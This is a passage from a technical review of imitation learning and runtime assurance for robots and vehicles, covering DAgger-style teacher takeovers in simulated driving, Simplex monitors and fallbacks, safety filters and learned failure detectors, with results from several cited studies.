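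| Moment | What the student does | Label with running memory | Label with cleared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third bad reading | Drives on | Brake | Drive |
| Fourth bad reading | Starts to brake | Brake | Drive |
| First good reading after the stop | Sets off | Stand still | Drive |

With its memory cleared, the teacher counts every bad reading as the first and has no stored latch. It would label the whole run "drive", and retraining on those labels would remove what the student had learned about braking.

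Even a teacher that follows the whole run can give wrong labels if its memory records what it commanded instead of what happened. The delivery robot's teacher enters Hold only when the measured speed is zero. If it used a two-second timer instead, it would enter Hold two seconds after commanding a stop, even if the student had not braked. If Hold then released the brakes, on the assumption that the robot was already stationary, the teacher's label for a robot moving at 10 m/s would be to coast.

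The same problem could affect the control units on Eu:CROPIS, whose software is allowed to switch units only once before a reset. If the teacher's flag records a switch that the student never made, the teacher will command safe mode at the next severe error, even though the spare unit is still available. Engineers should update such flags from the hardware's actual state.

Driving studies largely avoid these difficulties because PDM-Lite has no latch, so researchers can get a label from it for almost any moment of a stored run. For a teacher with a latch, they would have to replay the run from the beginning.

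### Who decides when the teacher takes over

Basic DAgger can leave a half-trained student in control even when it drives badly, which is dangerous outside a simulator. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a successor, AggreVaTe, in which the student starts each run and the teacher finishes it from a chosen point. Other variants differ mainly in who chooses that point.

For SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when a student's steering would differ too much from that of a rule-based teacher. The teacher then takes over, and only those states go into the new training data. The measure ignores braking, so a student that drives straight at an obstacle counts as safe whenever the teacher also steers straight, even if the teacher brakes. This would be a serious gap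 if the student were meant to learn emergency stops from the teacher.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human expert takes the wheel when the car looks unsafe and hands control back once it has recovered. Only the recoveries become training data. Kelly and colleagues argued that people give poor labels when control keeps switching at random, because the car seems to respond late. They note that their method doesn't suit tasks where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

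*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help. The method trains several copies of the student and treats a state as unfamiliar when the copies disagree. A separate network estimates the chance of completing the task. The robot hands control to the supervisor when a state is unfamiliar enough or success is unlikely enough, with thresholds set by how often the supervisor is willing to step in. It takes control back only under a stricter condition, which prevents rapid switching. Both tests could miss a frozen range sensor that reports an ordinary distance.

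### Takeovers in simulated driving

Three recent systems use PDM-Lite, or a modified version of it, to correct students in the CARLA simulator. The teacher runs in *shadow mode*, computing its own commands while the student drives and taking over only when a set condition is met.

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let the teacher, PDM-Lite, take over from the student for two seconds when it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the student's. Training on these takeovers alone raised the student's success rate on Bench2Drive only from 25.35% to 29.82%. They suggest that imitation makes the teacher's action more likely without suppressing the student's own wrong one.

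They therefore added *preference optimisation*, which trains the student to rank the teacher's action above its own. The two methods together reached 34.88%, and further rounds raised this to 40.83%. Success on emergency-braking routes rose from 36.67% to 56.67%.

The gains stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues blame the student's network, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise whether they are red or green. More corrections at junctions can't supply that information. The student still needed a hand-written creep rule to get moving after some stops.

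In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) start TakeVLA from a stronger student, SimLingo, which plans a path and a speed from a front-camera image and written instructions. PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds if it is slowing for traffic and the student hasn't responded for half a second, if a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, or if the car is stuck.

TakeVLA also trains on the one second before each takeover. That second has no recorded teacher action, so Gao and colleagues add a written label, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. SimLingo produces a short text before it plans its movements, so learning to write the warning earlier can also make it act earlier. In the first round, these labels raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds but barely changed the success rate.

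The success rate rose from 64.84% to 73.73% after three rounds, which also included reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. The time to collision hardly improved after the first round. Gao and colleagues think this is because PDM-Lite has information that the student's front camera doesn't provide.

TakeVLA also gives some evidence that retraining helps the student start moving again after a stop. With the creep rule switched off, retraining raised the success rate from 55.50% to 68.20% and reduced the share of routes that ran out of time from 12.39% to 9.22%. The student had learned part of what the rule does, but the full system still succeeded more often with the rule than without it.

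### RoG-DAgger

Both methods assume that the teacher's action is good to copy. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in the moments before a crash. They let SimLingo drive until it collided, then used PDM-Lite to generate an action for each step before the collision. They simulated each action to see whether it would have avoided the crash.

Only 55% of PDM-Lite's plans in the last second before a collision would have avoided it, compared with 72% over the last two seconds. Used as labels, the remaining plans would have taught the student actions that still ended in a crash.

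One reason is that PDM-Lite responds to a predicted collision by braking along its planned path, without checking whether the vehicle can stop in time. If an obstacle appears 8 metres ahead of a vehicle that needs 10 metres to stop, PDM-Lite's label is "brake", but only a swerve could avoid the obstacle. PDM-Lite rarely gets into such situations when it is driving, so this weakness matters much more when it is correcting a student.

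#### A wider set of corrections

Zhong and colleagues built a modified teacher, RoG-Expert, that searches for a better plan whenever PDM-Lite calls for an emergency stop:

1. Simulate full braking on the planned path, and keep that plan if it avoids the collision.
2. Otherwise, shift the path sideways near the predicted collision, in steps of 0.2 metres up to 3 metres. Discard any path that leaves the permitted lane.
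3. Combine each shifted path with a full stop. Inside a junction, where stopping may be dangerous, also try half and a quarter of the current speed.
4. Simulate each combination and keep those that avoid all other road users. Choose the highest speed, then the smallest shift.
5. If nothing works, brake fully on the original path.

On the same states, RoG-Expert's plans would have avoided the collision in 69% of cases in the last second before it and 81% in the last two seconds. The share fell from 95% at 1.6–2 seconds before the collision to 58% in the last 0.4 seconds. These figures are estimates because the simulation assumes that other road users don't react.

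#### When to take over

The teacher has to take over late enough that the student reaches the dangerous states it needs to learn about, but early enough that the teacher can still demonstrate a successful correction. Zhong and colleagues therefore have the teacher take over when ordinary braking no longer works but another plan still does.

The teacher takes over immediately if full braking would still end in a collision within 1 second and it has found a plan that avoids the collision. If the collision is 1–1.5 seconds away, the teacher takes over only after finding such a plan in two of four consecutive frames. This reduces false alarms, much as the delivery robot's count does. If the collision is less than 1 second away and the teacher finds no such plan, it brakes as hard as it can.

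In a separate set of runs, the student keeps control until it hits something or breaks a traffic rule. The training data include the two seconds before the event, labelled with the teacher's plans, and the two seconds in which the teacher recovers. In both sets, the teacher also takes over if the car has barely moved for ten seconds while the teacher's plan is to drive.

The takeover rule is a monitor, so Zhong and colleagues evaluated it as one by comparing four rules on the same recorded driving, which included 276 stretches that ended in a collision and 699 that didn't. The table counts the first time each rule fired in a stretch.

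| Takeover rule | In the last 2 seconds | Too early | Never | Fired without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering disagreement, as in TakeAD | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Student fails to slow down, as in TakeVLA | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Collision predicted at constant speed, as in TakeVLA | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| RoG-DAgger's rule | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

RoG-DAgger's rule timed takeovers best, but it missed a fifth of the collisions, far more than the other rules did. Many of these were with roadside objects that the teacher's collision check doesn't represent properly, such as open car doors. The misses do little harm in training, since the runs without early takeovers still record those crashes, but the rule would be a poor choice as the only safeguard on a working car.

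When the takeover came 0.3 seconds later, the car still hit the road user in 28.0% of cases, up from 11.1%. Taking over earlier gave no clear benefit.

#### Matching the student's view

RoG-Expert plans only around road users that the student's front camera can see, much as Nguyen and colleagues limited their expert in *LEAD*. When something outside the camera's view causes a crash, Zhong and colleagues discard the labels from before the crash and keep only those from the recovery.

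This makes RoG-Expert a worse driver than PDM-Lite, especially on routes that require giving way.

#### Results

Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 samples in a single round and retrained SimLingo on a mix of these and its original data. They also retrained it using TakeVLA's takeover rules, with PDM-Lite as the teacher but without the reinforcement learning. They evaluated on Bench2Drive, the longer routes of Longest6 v2, and Fail2Drive, which tests driving among unfamiliar objects and traffic situations.

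| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score | Fail2Drive success rate in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo before retraining | 85.1 | 67.3% | 22 | 55.0% |
| Retrained with TakeVLA's takeover rules | 87.6 | 67.4% | 36 | 58.3% |
| Retrained with RoG-DAgger | 90.1 | 73.3% | 45 | 63.0% |
| RoG-Expert (teacher) | 93.4 | 81.8% | 55 | Not reported |
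| PDM-Lite (teacher) | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | Not reported |

As DAgger's theory predicts, the gain was largest on the long routes, where errors have the most time to build up. On Bench2Drive, RoG-DAgger did about as well as the published TakeVLA, with about a third as many new samples and no reinforcement learning.

The average includes some skills that didn't improve. Success at merging rose from 54% to 67%, but success on emergency-braking routes fell from 88% to 85%, and on giving way from 53% to 50%. Both drops are small, but these results show no sign that retraining improved the student's emergency stops, the part of its driving closest to a fallback.

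The results on Fail2Drive were also uneven. The retrained student often stopped for a fully blocked road, which its training routes did not include, and succeeded in 80% of those tests. It succeeded in only 20% of the tests in which a wall blocked the road. In one recorded failure, it seemed to recognise the wall at close range but braked too weakly. It was sometimes so cautious near unusual construction sites that it ran out of time.

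Zhong and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Part removed | Change in driving score | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider set of corrections | −2.72 | −5.61 |
| Takeovers before collisions | −3.39 | −7.70 |
| Matched view | −0.61 | −2.93 |
| Labels from before takeovers | −2.35 | −5.56 |

Without the takeovers before collisions in the training data, the success rate fell to about 65.6%, almost the same as this version of SimLingo had at the start. Some of that loss could come from having less data, so Zhong and colleagues also cut the full method's data to the same size, which lowered its success rate by only 1.5 points. The choice of situations therefore mattered more than their number. The effect of the matched view is less certain, because each result comes from a single trained student.

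A better teacher wasn't enough by itself either. When Zhong and colleagues combined RoG-Expert with TakeVLA's takeover rules, the driving score was 86.8, no better than the 87.6 with PDM-Lite. They think the rules trigger takeovers too early for the student to reach situations where the better corrections would matter.

### Cloning and DAgger in furniture assembly

*From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) compared cloning with DAgger on a simulated robot arm attaching a leg to a table. The teacher was a cloned network combined with a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, that corrected each movement. This teacher was not modular. It succeeded in 98% of trials.

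A student that received the exact positions of all the parts succeeded in 78% of trials after training on 10,000 of the teacher's runs, and in 80% after training on 100,000. Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials, so the difference could be chance. A DAgger student reached 90% with only about 2,000 runs. On a harder task, assembling a round table, cloning levelled off at 56% and DAgger at 71%, while the teacher succeeded in 94% of trials.

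These results support the idea that a student needs examples of its own mistakes more than extra examples of success. But DAgger didn't close the gap. Ankile and colleagues attribute this to the way the student plans a block of movements and carries out eight of them before using a new observation, which keeps it from correcting an error until all eight are done. At the delivery robot's rate of ten readings a second, such a student could respond to a third bad reading up to 0.7 seconds late, after travelling another 7 metres.

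Ankile and colleagues also disturbed the parts at random during testing. The students that acted in blocks, including the DAgger student, lost 19–26 percentage points, while the teacher lost 12. Retraining on its own mistakes had not made the DAgger student as robust as its teacher to these disturbances.

### What retraining can and cannot restore

DAgger most directly addresses compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues' discouraging results for continuous commands concern students that learn only from recordings, in which the teacher never deviates in certain directions. A DAgger student does deviate, and the teacher then labels the states it reaches with corrective commands. These labels can also help a student that misreads its own history. If the delivery robot's student wrongly kept driving after a fault, its next training set pairs that history with the label "brake".

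DAgger does little about rare faults. If the monitor trips once in ten hours when the teacher is driving, it will trip about as rarely when the student is driving. Each mistake gives more labels than before, but engineers still have to wait for the fault to occur or cause it themselves.

DAgger also doesn't give the student information that is hidden from it. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022), a DAgger student that receives only an outdated state still learns the teacher's action averaged over the states it might now be in. The delivery robot's student would therefore still choose 9.9 m/s in the corridor with the hidden door signal. DAgger could teach it to brake once it sees the open door, but braking then may be too late.

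For a student without memory, DAgger can make the policy worse. Suppose the monitor trips five hours into such a student's ten-hour run. The student drives off at the next good reading, and nobody resets the teacher's latch. The teacher labels the remaining five hours "stand still", although the readings look the same as before. If engineers combine this run with the original ten-hour recording and train on squared error, the student's command for a good reading falls from 9.98 to about 7.5 m/s. The robot would drive too slowly when nothing was wrong and still not stop when it should.

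DAgger also can't make a student's behavior change more sharply at a threshold than its network allows. If the student creeps along just past a threshold where it should have stopped, DAgger records many errors there. Retraining on them can move the gradual change to the safer side of the threshold, so that the student slows down too early instead of too late.

DAgger collects the student's own mistakes, such as drifting off course or braking late. Letting the student drive for longer won't produce faults it doesn't cause, such as a frozen range sensor or a failed motor. None of these DAgger studies injects hardware or sensor faults during retraining. The random disturbances in Ankile and colleagues' tests come closest, but those disturbances moved the parts and left the robot's hardware and sensors working.

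Engineers could combine the two methods on the delivery robot by covering its range sensor at random moments while the student drives. The teacher would receive the same readings, with its counter and latch running, and each run would continue through the stop and past a reset. The new data would include the student's late braking and early restarts as well as its correct stops.

This works because the delivery robot's teacher uses the same sensor as the student. PDM-Lite instead reads positions directly from the simulator, so if an engineer blacked out the student's camera, PDM-Lite would keep driving normally and its labels would train the student to do the same. Before injecting sensor faults, engineers would have to give such a teacher a monitor for the student's sensors and a fallback for when those sensors fail.

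## Runtime assurance: monitors and fallbacks placed around the student

Retraining can make the delivery robot's student brake more reliably, but it can't guarantee the student will brake for every fault. Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by placing a separate monitor and a trusted fallback around the student while it operates. The best-known such design is the *Simplex architecture*. According to Nesti and colleagues, it began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers without stopping the machines.

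Simplex has three components. The student, or another unverified controller, normally runs the machine. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly, though it may only be able to stop the machine. A *decision module* checks each command from the student and switches to the fallback when the command would be too risky.

### The safety argument

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. At each decision, the module predicts every state the machine could reach before the next decision if it followed the student's command. The module accepts the command only if the machine would stay safe during that time and end up in a recoverable state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

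If the machine starts in R, it stays safe whatever the student does. The proof is by induction:

1. At the first decision, the machine is in R by assumption.
2. Suppose the machine is in R at some later decision. If the module accepts the student's command, the machine stays safe and is in R at the next decision, because the module checked both conditions.
3. If the module rejects the command, the fallback takes over from a state in R, so the machine stays safe. It is still in R at the next decision, because the fallback only has to carry on.

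The argument does not depend on how the student chooses its commands, so a student that gave random commands would be as safe as a perfect copy of the teacher, though it would get much less done.

For the delivery robot approaching an obstacle, R contains the states with enough room to stop. As in the formal proof, the robot needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s at its usual braking of 5 m/s², and it covers another metre in the 0.1 seconds before the next decision. The module must therefore switch at the first decision where the obstacle is less than 11 metres away. If the threshold were 10 metres, a decision at 10.1 metres would allow another metre of driving, and the robot would start to brake 9.1 metres from the obstacle and hit it at 3 m/s.

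With Simplex, a few lines of ordinary code enforce this 11-metre rule, so engineers don't have to verify the network.

Ordinary code can also implement the teacher's latch. If engineers keep the counter and the Hold mode outside the student, even a student without memory can drive the robot, because its commands can't restart a robot in Hold. Simplex designs often return control automatically once the machine is well inside R. For this robot, engineers would have to require the operator's reset instead.

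### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that the module estimates the state correctly, models the motion correctly, always acts on time, and covers the fault that occurs. The table shows what happens on the delivery robot if one of these assumptions fails while the threshold stays at 11 metres.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Worst-case impact speed | Threshold that would prevent it |
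|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | The sensor overstates distances by 1 metre | 3.2 m/s | 12 m |
| Model | On a wet floor, the robot brakes at only 4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s | 13.5 m |
| Timing | The module stalls for 0.3 seconds | 5.5 m/s | 14 m |
| Coverage | The sensor freezes at 31.2 metres | 10 m/s | None |

A threshold of 17.5 metres would protect against the first three failures even if they happened together. But the robot would then stop for many obstacles it could have approached safely.

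A larger threshold doesn't help with the frozen sensor, because the measured distance never falls. The module needs a second sensor or a separate check, such as an alarm when the wheels turn but the measured distance stays the same. Being able to diagnose faults therefore matters as much for the decision module as for the student.

Some hazards take the robot out of R before the module can act. If a person steps out 8 metres ahead, the robot can't stop in time even if it brakes at once. Engineers have to prevent this by making the robot drive more slowly wherever people might step out.

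In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested what happens when a safety filter's model is wrong. A *safety filter* replaces a risky command with the closest acceptable one instead of always switching fully to a fallback. They added one to a simulated racing car driven by a network that had learned by trial and error. On three difficult tracks, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it. They then made the track more slippery without updating the filter's model. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps at the filter's most permissive setting and completed every lap at the most cautious one.

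A neural network's commands can arrive late because such networks usually run on graphics processors and general-purpose operating systems, whose response times vary. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the safety monitor and the fallback on an isolated part of the same chip. If the network's command is late, the fallback takes over. The isolation also protects the fallback from an attacker who gains control of the network's software, though a fault that stopped the whole chip would still disable the network and the fallback.

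### Shielding a cloned controller

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a small outdoor robot meant to deliver parcels. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path to avoid leaving the pavement. Its fallback is a simple path-following controller.

Finding R is the hardest part. Jäger and colleagues divided the robot's possible positions and headings, relative to the path, into cells. They kept a cell only if reachability analysis proved that the fallback could return the robot to its path from anywhere in the cell without straying more than 1 metre from the path. The computation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback.

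A cell may be recoverable on a gentle bend but not on a sharp one, so they did the calculation separately for narrow ranges of curvature. In operation, the module uses only the ranges that occur on the path ahead. If it had to allow for every possible bend, R would be smaller and the fallback would interrupt the student more often.

They also used two fallbacks, one that could recover from more states and one that recovered more quickly on average. The module accepted a command if either fallback could recover afterwards. In simulation, this let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before a fallback took over, compared with 0.39–0.41 metres with a single fallback.

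To test the guarantee, they made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that followed the model exactly, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the real robot, the same method failed badly at first:

| How far ahead the module predicted | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one decision) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
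| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The model leaves out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting further ahead made up for this by triggering the fallback earlier. But the researchers found the right margin by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover it. Even with no violations in 70 interventions, the true violation rate could be as high as about 4%.

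All three violations with the 0.5-second prediction occurred when the system with two fallbacks switched directly to the faster fallback. The second fallback gave the main controller more freedom but also added a new way for the system to fail.

The module also had trouble estimating how sharply the path bends, which it calculates from nearby waypoints. Using few waypoints makes the estimate noisy and triggers needless interventions, but using many can make the module miss a sudden bend. In one run, a jump in the planned path briefly triggered the fallback when nothing was wrong.

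Jäger and colleagues injected all these faults into a classical controller. They then replaced it with a neural network that had cloned a person's driving, and tested the network in three runs on an urban track with a 0.6-second prediction. The fallback took over once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These figures exclude activations at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to jumps in the path.

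The runs show that a wrapper can leave a cloned student in control almost all the time. They are weaker evidence that the wrapper prevented an accident, because the study reports no runs without the wrapper and nobody injected faults while the student was driving. The teacher was also a person, so it had no explicit monitor that cloning could have failed to copy.

### Keeping part of the ACAS Xu table

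In ACAS Xu, the original table can replace any single decision by the networks, so a safety net can restore the teacher's advice without a model of how the aircraft moves. Damour and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a net. It keeps the parts of the table that the networks copy badly:

1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
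2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Use verification tools to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box.
4. If the network could give an advisory that isn't on the table's list, store that box and its part of the table.
5. In flight, find the current box before each decision. Use the table if the box is one of those stored, and the network otherwise.

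The memory needed for the stored boxes depends on how closely the networks reproduce the table. With networks from earlier work, the boxes took up 974 kB. Damour and colleagues also trained their own networks on the entire table, encouraging overfitting because the goal was to reproduce it. With these networks, the stored boxes took up only about 4 kB. At 24 bytes per box, this implies that roughly 170 of 304,000 boxes failed, compared with about 40,600 for the earlier networks.

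The 24 bytes hold only the limits of a box, so storing the table's scores as well would take somewhat more memory, though the total should still be small. In slides about the project, Pagetti (2023) reports that replacing the tables with networks reduces overall memory from 4 GB to 3 MB.

These figures cover only encounters with no vertical separation and one pair of aircraft speeds, which the researchers chose because it is usually the worst case. Covering every pair of speed ranges would require 121 times as many boxes. If the retrained networks failed in the same share of boxes, the list would still be smaller than 1 MB. But the exact checks took 48–63 hours for each design, so checking all the boxes at the same rate would take at least eight months.

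This method repairs what distillation loses more directly than the others discussed here, because it finds where student and teacher disagree and restores the teacher's decision there. The copy is still imperfect, because in about 13% of the boxes the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box.

The combined system also keeps the teacher's faults. If the table itself would cause one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the combined system could cause it too. If a sensor reports the wrong position, both the table and the networks receive the wrong input. The approach also needs inputs that engineers can divide into a manageable number of boxes, which rules out students that work from camera images.

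### Can a student come to depend on its wrapper?

A wrapper that prevents every accident during training may also prevent the student from learning to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this with 880 agents. These learned by trial and error instead of copying a teacher, so the results are only indirect evidence about distilled students.

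One task was to balance a pendulum. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, by coming within 20 metres of another craft at no more than 0.2 m/s. The docking wrapper enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer. After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested each agent with and without its wrapper.

The table shows average success rates with one of the training algorithms and a wrapper that simulates its fallback before each decision. Some agents received a penalty whenever the wrapper intervened.

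| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes come to depend on the wrapper, and Hamilton and colleagues found that this varies with the random seed used in training. Penalties made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Agents trained without a wrapper and penalized for breaking the limits learned to succeed both with and without one.

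*Safety Filtering While Training*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), reports a more extreme case. A simulated drone learned to fly a figure of eight inside a safety filter, with a small penalty each time the filter corrected it. It scored 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 11.2 without it. When the penalty was 100 times larger, the average score was 210.7 with or without the filter, but scores varied much more without it. All the drones broke their safety limits without the filter, including those whose scores didn't fall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter after training.

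Adding the filter only after training also lowered scores. Drones trained with neither a filter nor penalties scored 222.1 on their own but only 200.2 with the filter. Such a drone can keep issuing commands that would cross a limit while the filter keeps overriding them, which makes its flight jerky. A distilled student could have the same problem if it first runs with its wrapper in operation rather than in training.

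#### Training and deploying with the same filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that dependence need not reduce performance. If an agent trains inside a perfect filter and keeps that filter in operation, its performance can approach that of the best possible safe policy as training continues. The theorem has several conditions:

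- The filter prevents every violation and changes a command only when it has to.
- Every training run starts in a state from which the system can stay safe.
- The system, its rewards and the filter don't change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.

The proof relies mainly on two properties of a perfect filter. It leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. It also lets only safe commands reach the machine, whatever policy runs inside it. The best reward achievable with the filter is therefore the same as the best reward achievable by any safe policy.

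This is compatible with the controller depending on the filter. Suppose the delivery robot's controller is trained with a perfect filter that brakes before every wall. A controller that always commands 10 m/s earns the same reward as one that commands the stop itself, because the robot stops in time either way. Both are optimal with the filter, so training doesn't favour the safer one, but the first would crash without the filter. A penalty for corrections makes training favour the controller that stops itself, which may be why larger penalties helped Pizarro Bejarano's drones.

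The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning, and it doesn't cover imperfect filters. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. Before each action, one filter simulated whether the car could still come to a safe stop, and it allowed no violations in either task. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. Final performance with both filters was at least as good as without one.

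When engineers distil a teacher that runs inside a wrapper, they have to choose whether to record the commands the teacher proposed or the commands the machine executed. A student trained on the proposals copies any unsafe ones that the wrapper corrected, while a student trained on the executed commands gets examples of the corrections.

DAgger raises a similar problem because it collects training data while the student drives. If the delivery robot's student always drives inside the 11-metre wrapper, the data will contain no examples of it 9 metres from a wall at full speed, so the student won't have practised that situation if the wrapper fails. Engineers could collect those examples in simulation with the wrapper switched off, then turn it back on for operation.

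### Monitors that learn to recognise failure

Engineers can calculate R for a robot that follows a path, but not for one that has to judge from a camera image whether a corridor is blocked. In the second case, they can train the monitor as well. A trained monitor may accept a state that isn't recoverable, so the proof by induction no longer applies, and the monitor's reliability has to be estimated statistically.

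In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) built a failure detector into a cloned navigation policy for a four-legged robot. The policy learned from 30 hours of successful driving by remote control, with no examples of failure. It compresses each camera image into a short code, and its training keeps the codes of familiar images close to a standard bell curve. The detector's score measures how far the code for a new image lies from that curve:

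score = KL[q(z | image) ‖ N(0, I)].

Here q is the distribution of codes z for the image, N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, and KL measures how much two distributions differ.

Wang, Loo and Hsu set the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*. They measured the scores in successful runs held out from training, and placed the threshold so that a chosen share of those runs, such as 95%, would stay below it throughout.

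When an alarm goes off, the system finds which part of the image contributed most to the score. If the problem is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot backs up along the path it took. If repeated attempts don't return the score to normal, the robot stops and calls for help. With this system, the robot completed a 300-metre indoor and outdoor route without human intervention.

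The threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the runs used to set it contain no failures. The limit on false alarms holds only if normal operation resembles those runs. Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be troublesome, because if it applied to every ten seconds of normal driving, the robot would have about 18 false alarms an hour.

An unfamiliar image is also an imperfect sign of danger. The robot should stop and call for help when its camera goes black, and a black image looks very different from the training data. A camera frozen on a clear corridor would be harder to detect because the image looks ordinary.

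#### RoboMonitor and the humanoid monitor

*RoboMonitor* monitors a robot arm from outside the policy, using camera images and the task instruction. It trains first on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings, then on a small number of episodes in which people have marked the task's stages and any failures.

The monitor learned to identify stages much more easily than failures. With 52 labelled episodes, it identified the current stage correctly 93.1% of the time, and with 100 episodes, 93.6%. Its average precision for failures, a measure of how well it ranks failures above normal moments, rose from 46% to 72% with the same increase in episodes. The rarity of failures is therefore a problem for a learned monitor too, although engineers can collect failure examples for it without retraining the student.

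The full system completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting tasks and 35 of 40 packing tasks on a real robot. On the real robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 59% to 96%. It never started a recovery without a failure in those 80 runs, but the true rate of unneeded recoveries could still be nearly 4% per run.

The humanoid monitor described earlier estimates something closer to R, because it learns to predict whether a walking robot can still recover its balance. It warns an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot hits the ground, but a fallback meant to prevent the fall has less time than that, because it must act while recovery is still possible. A warning that comes too late to prevent the fall could still help the robot protect itself.

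### Choosing between verified and learned monitors

| | Verified monitors | Learned monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any command from the student, as long as the model and state estimate are right | Situations that are hard to describe in equations, but with some missed failures |
| Evidence of missed failures | Crashes in 10 of 60 laps when Borquez and Fisac changed the friction | 3 of 18 failures missed by *RoboMonitor* on a real robot |
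| Main cause of false alarms | A recoverable set that is too small, or noisy estimates | Harmless situations that look unfamiliar or resemble a failure |
| Preparation | About 100 minutes of computing per fallback for Jäger and colleagues, after engineers had written the model | 25 hours of recordings and 52–100 labelled episodes for *RoboMonitor* |
| Time per check | 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst for Jäger and colleagues | 180–200 ms for *RoboMonitor* |

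The times come from different tasks and computers, but the gap is large enough to matter. If the delivery robot's module needed 0.2 seconds per decision instead of 0.1, its threshold would rise from 11 to 12 metres. Even for a verified monitor, the longest measured time isn't a proven upper limit, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

The delivery robot could use both kinds. A verified module would enforce the 11-metre rule and hold the latch. A learned monitor would check for problems such as a blocked corridor, and could only request a slowdown or stop. If it missed a problem, the 11-metre rule would still apply, and a false alarm would delay the robot but not cause a collision with anything ahead.

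Borquez and Fisac combined the two kinds in a different way, using a learned measure of confidence to set how cautious their verified filter should be. The filter calculates the car's clearance h along the best of three emergency manoeuvres and limits how fast it can shrink:

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h.

The filter lets the clearance shrink by at most 8% per step at the cautious setting (γ = 0.08) and 55% at the permissive setting (γ = 0.55). A second network checks how closely the driver's sensor readings resemble those from its training, and the filter becomes more cautious when they look unfamiliar.

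On the normal track, the combined system averaged 30.2 seconds per lap, compared with 31.4 for the cautious filter. On the slippery track, it completed all 60 laps and was half a second faster per lap than the cautious filter.

The second network can't detect friction. It made the filter more restrictive at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and the slippery surface happened to be most dangerous there. On a slippery but familiar straight, the network's confidence would probably stay high and the filter would remain permissive.
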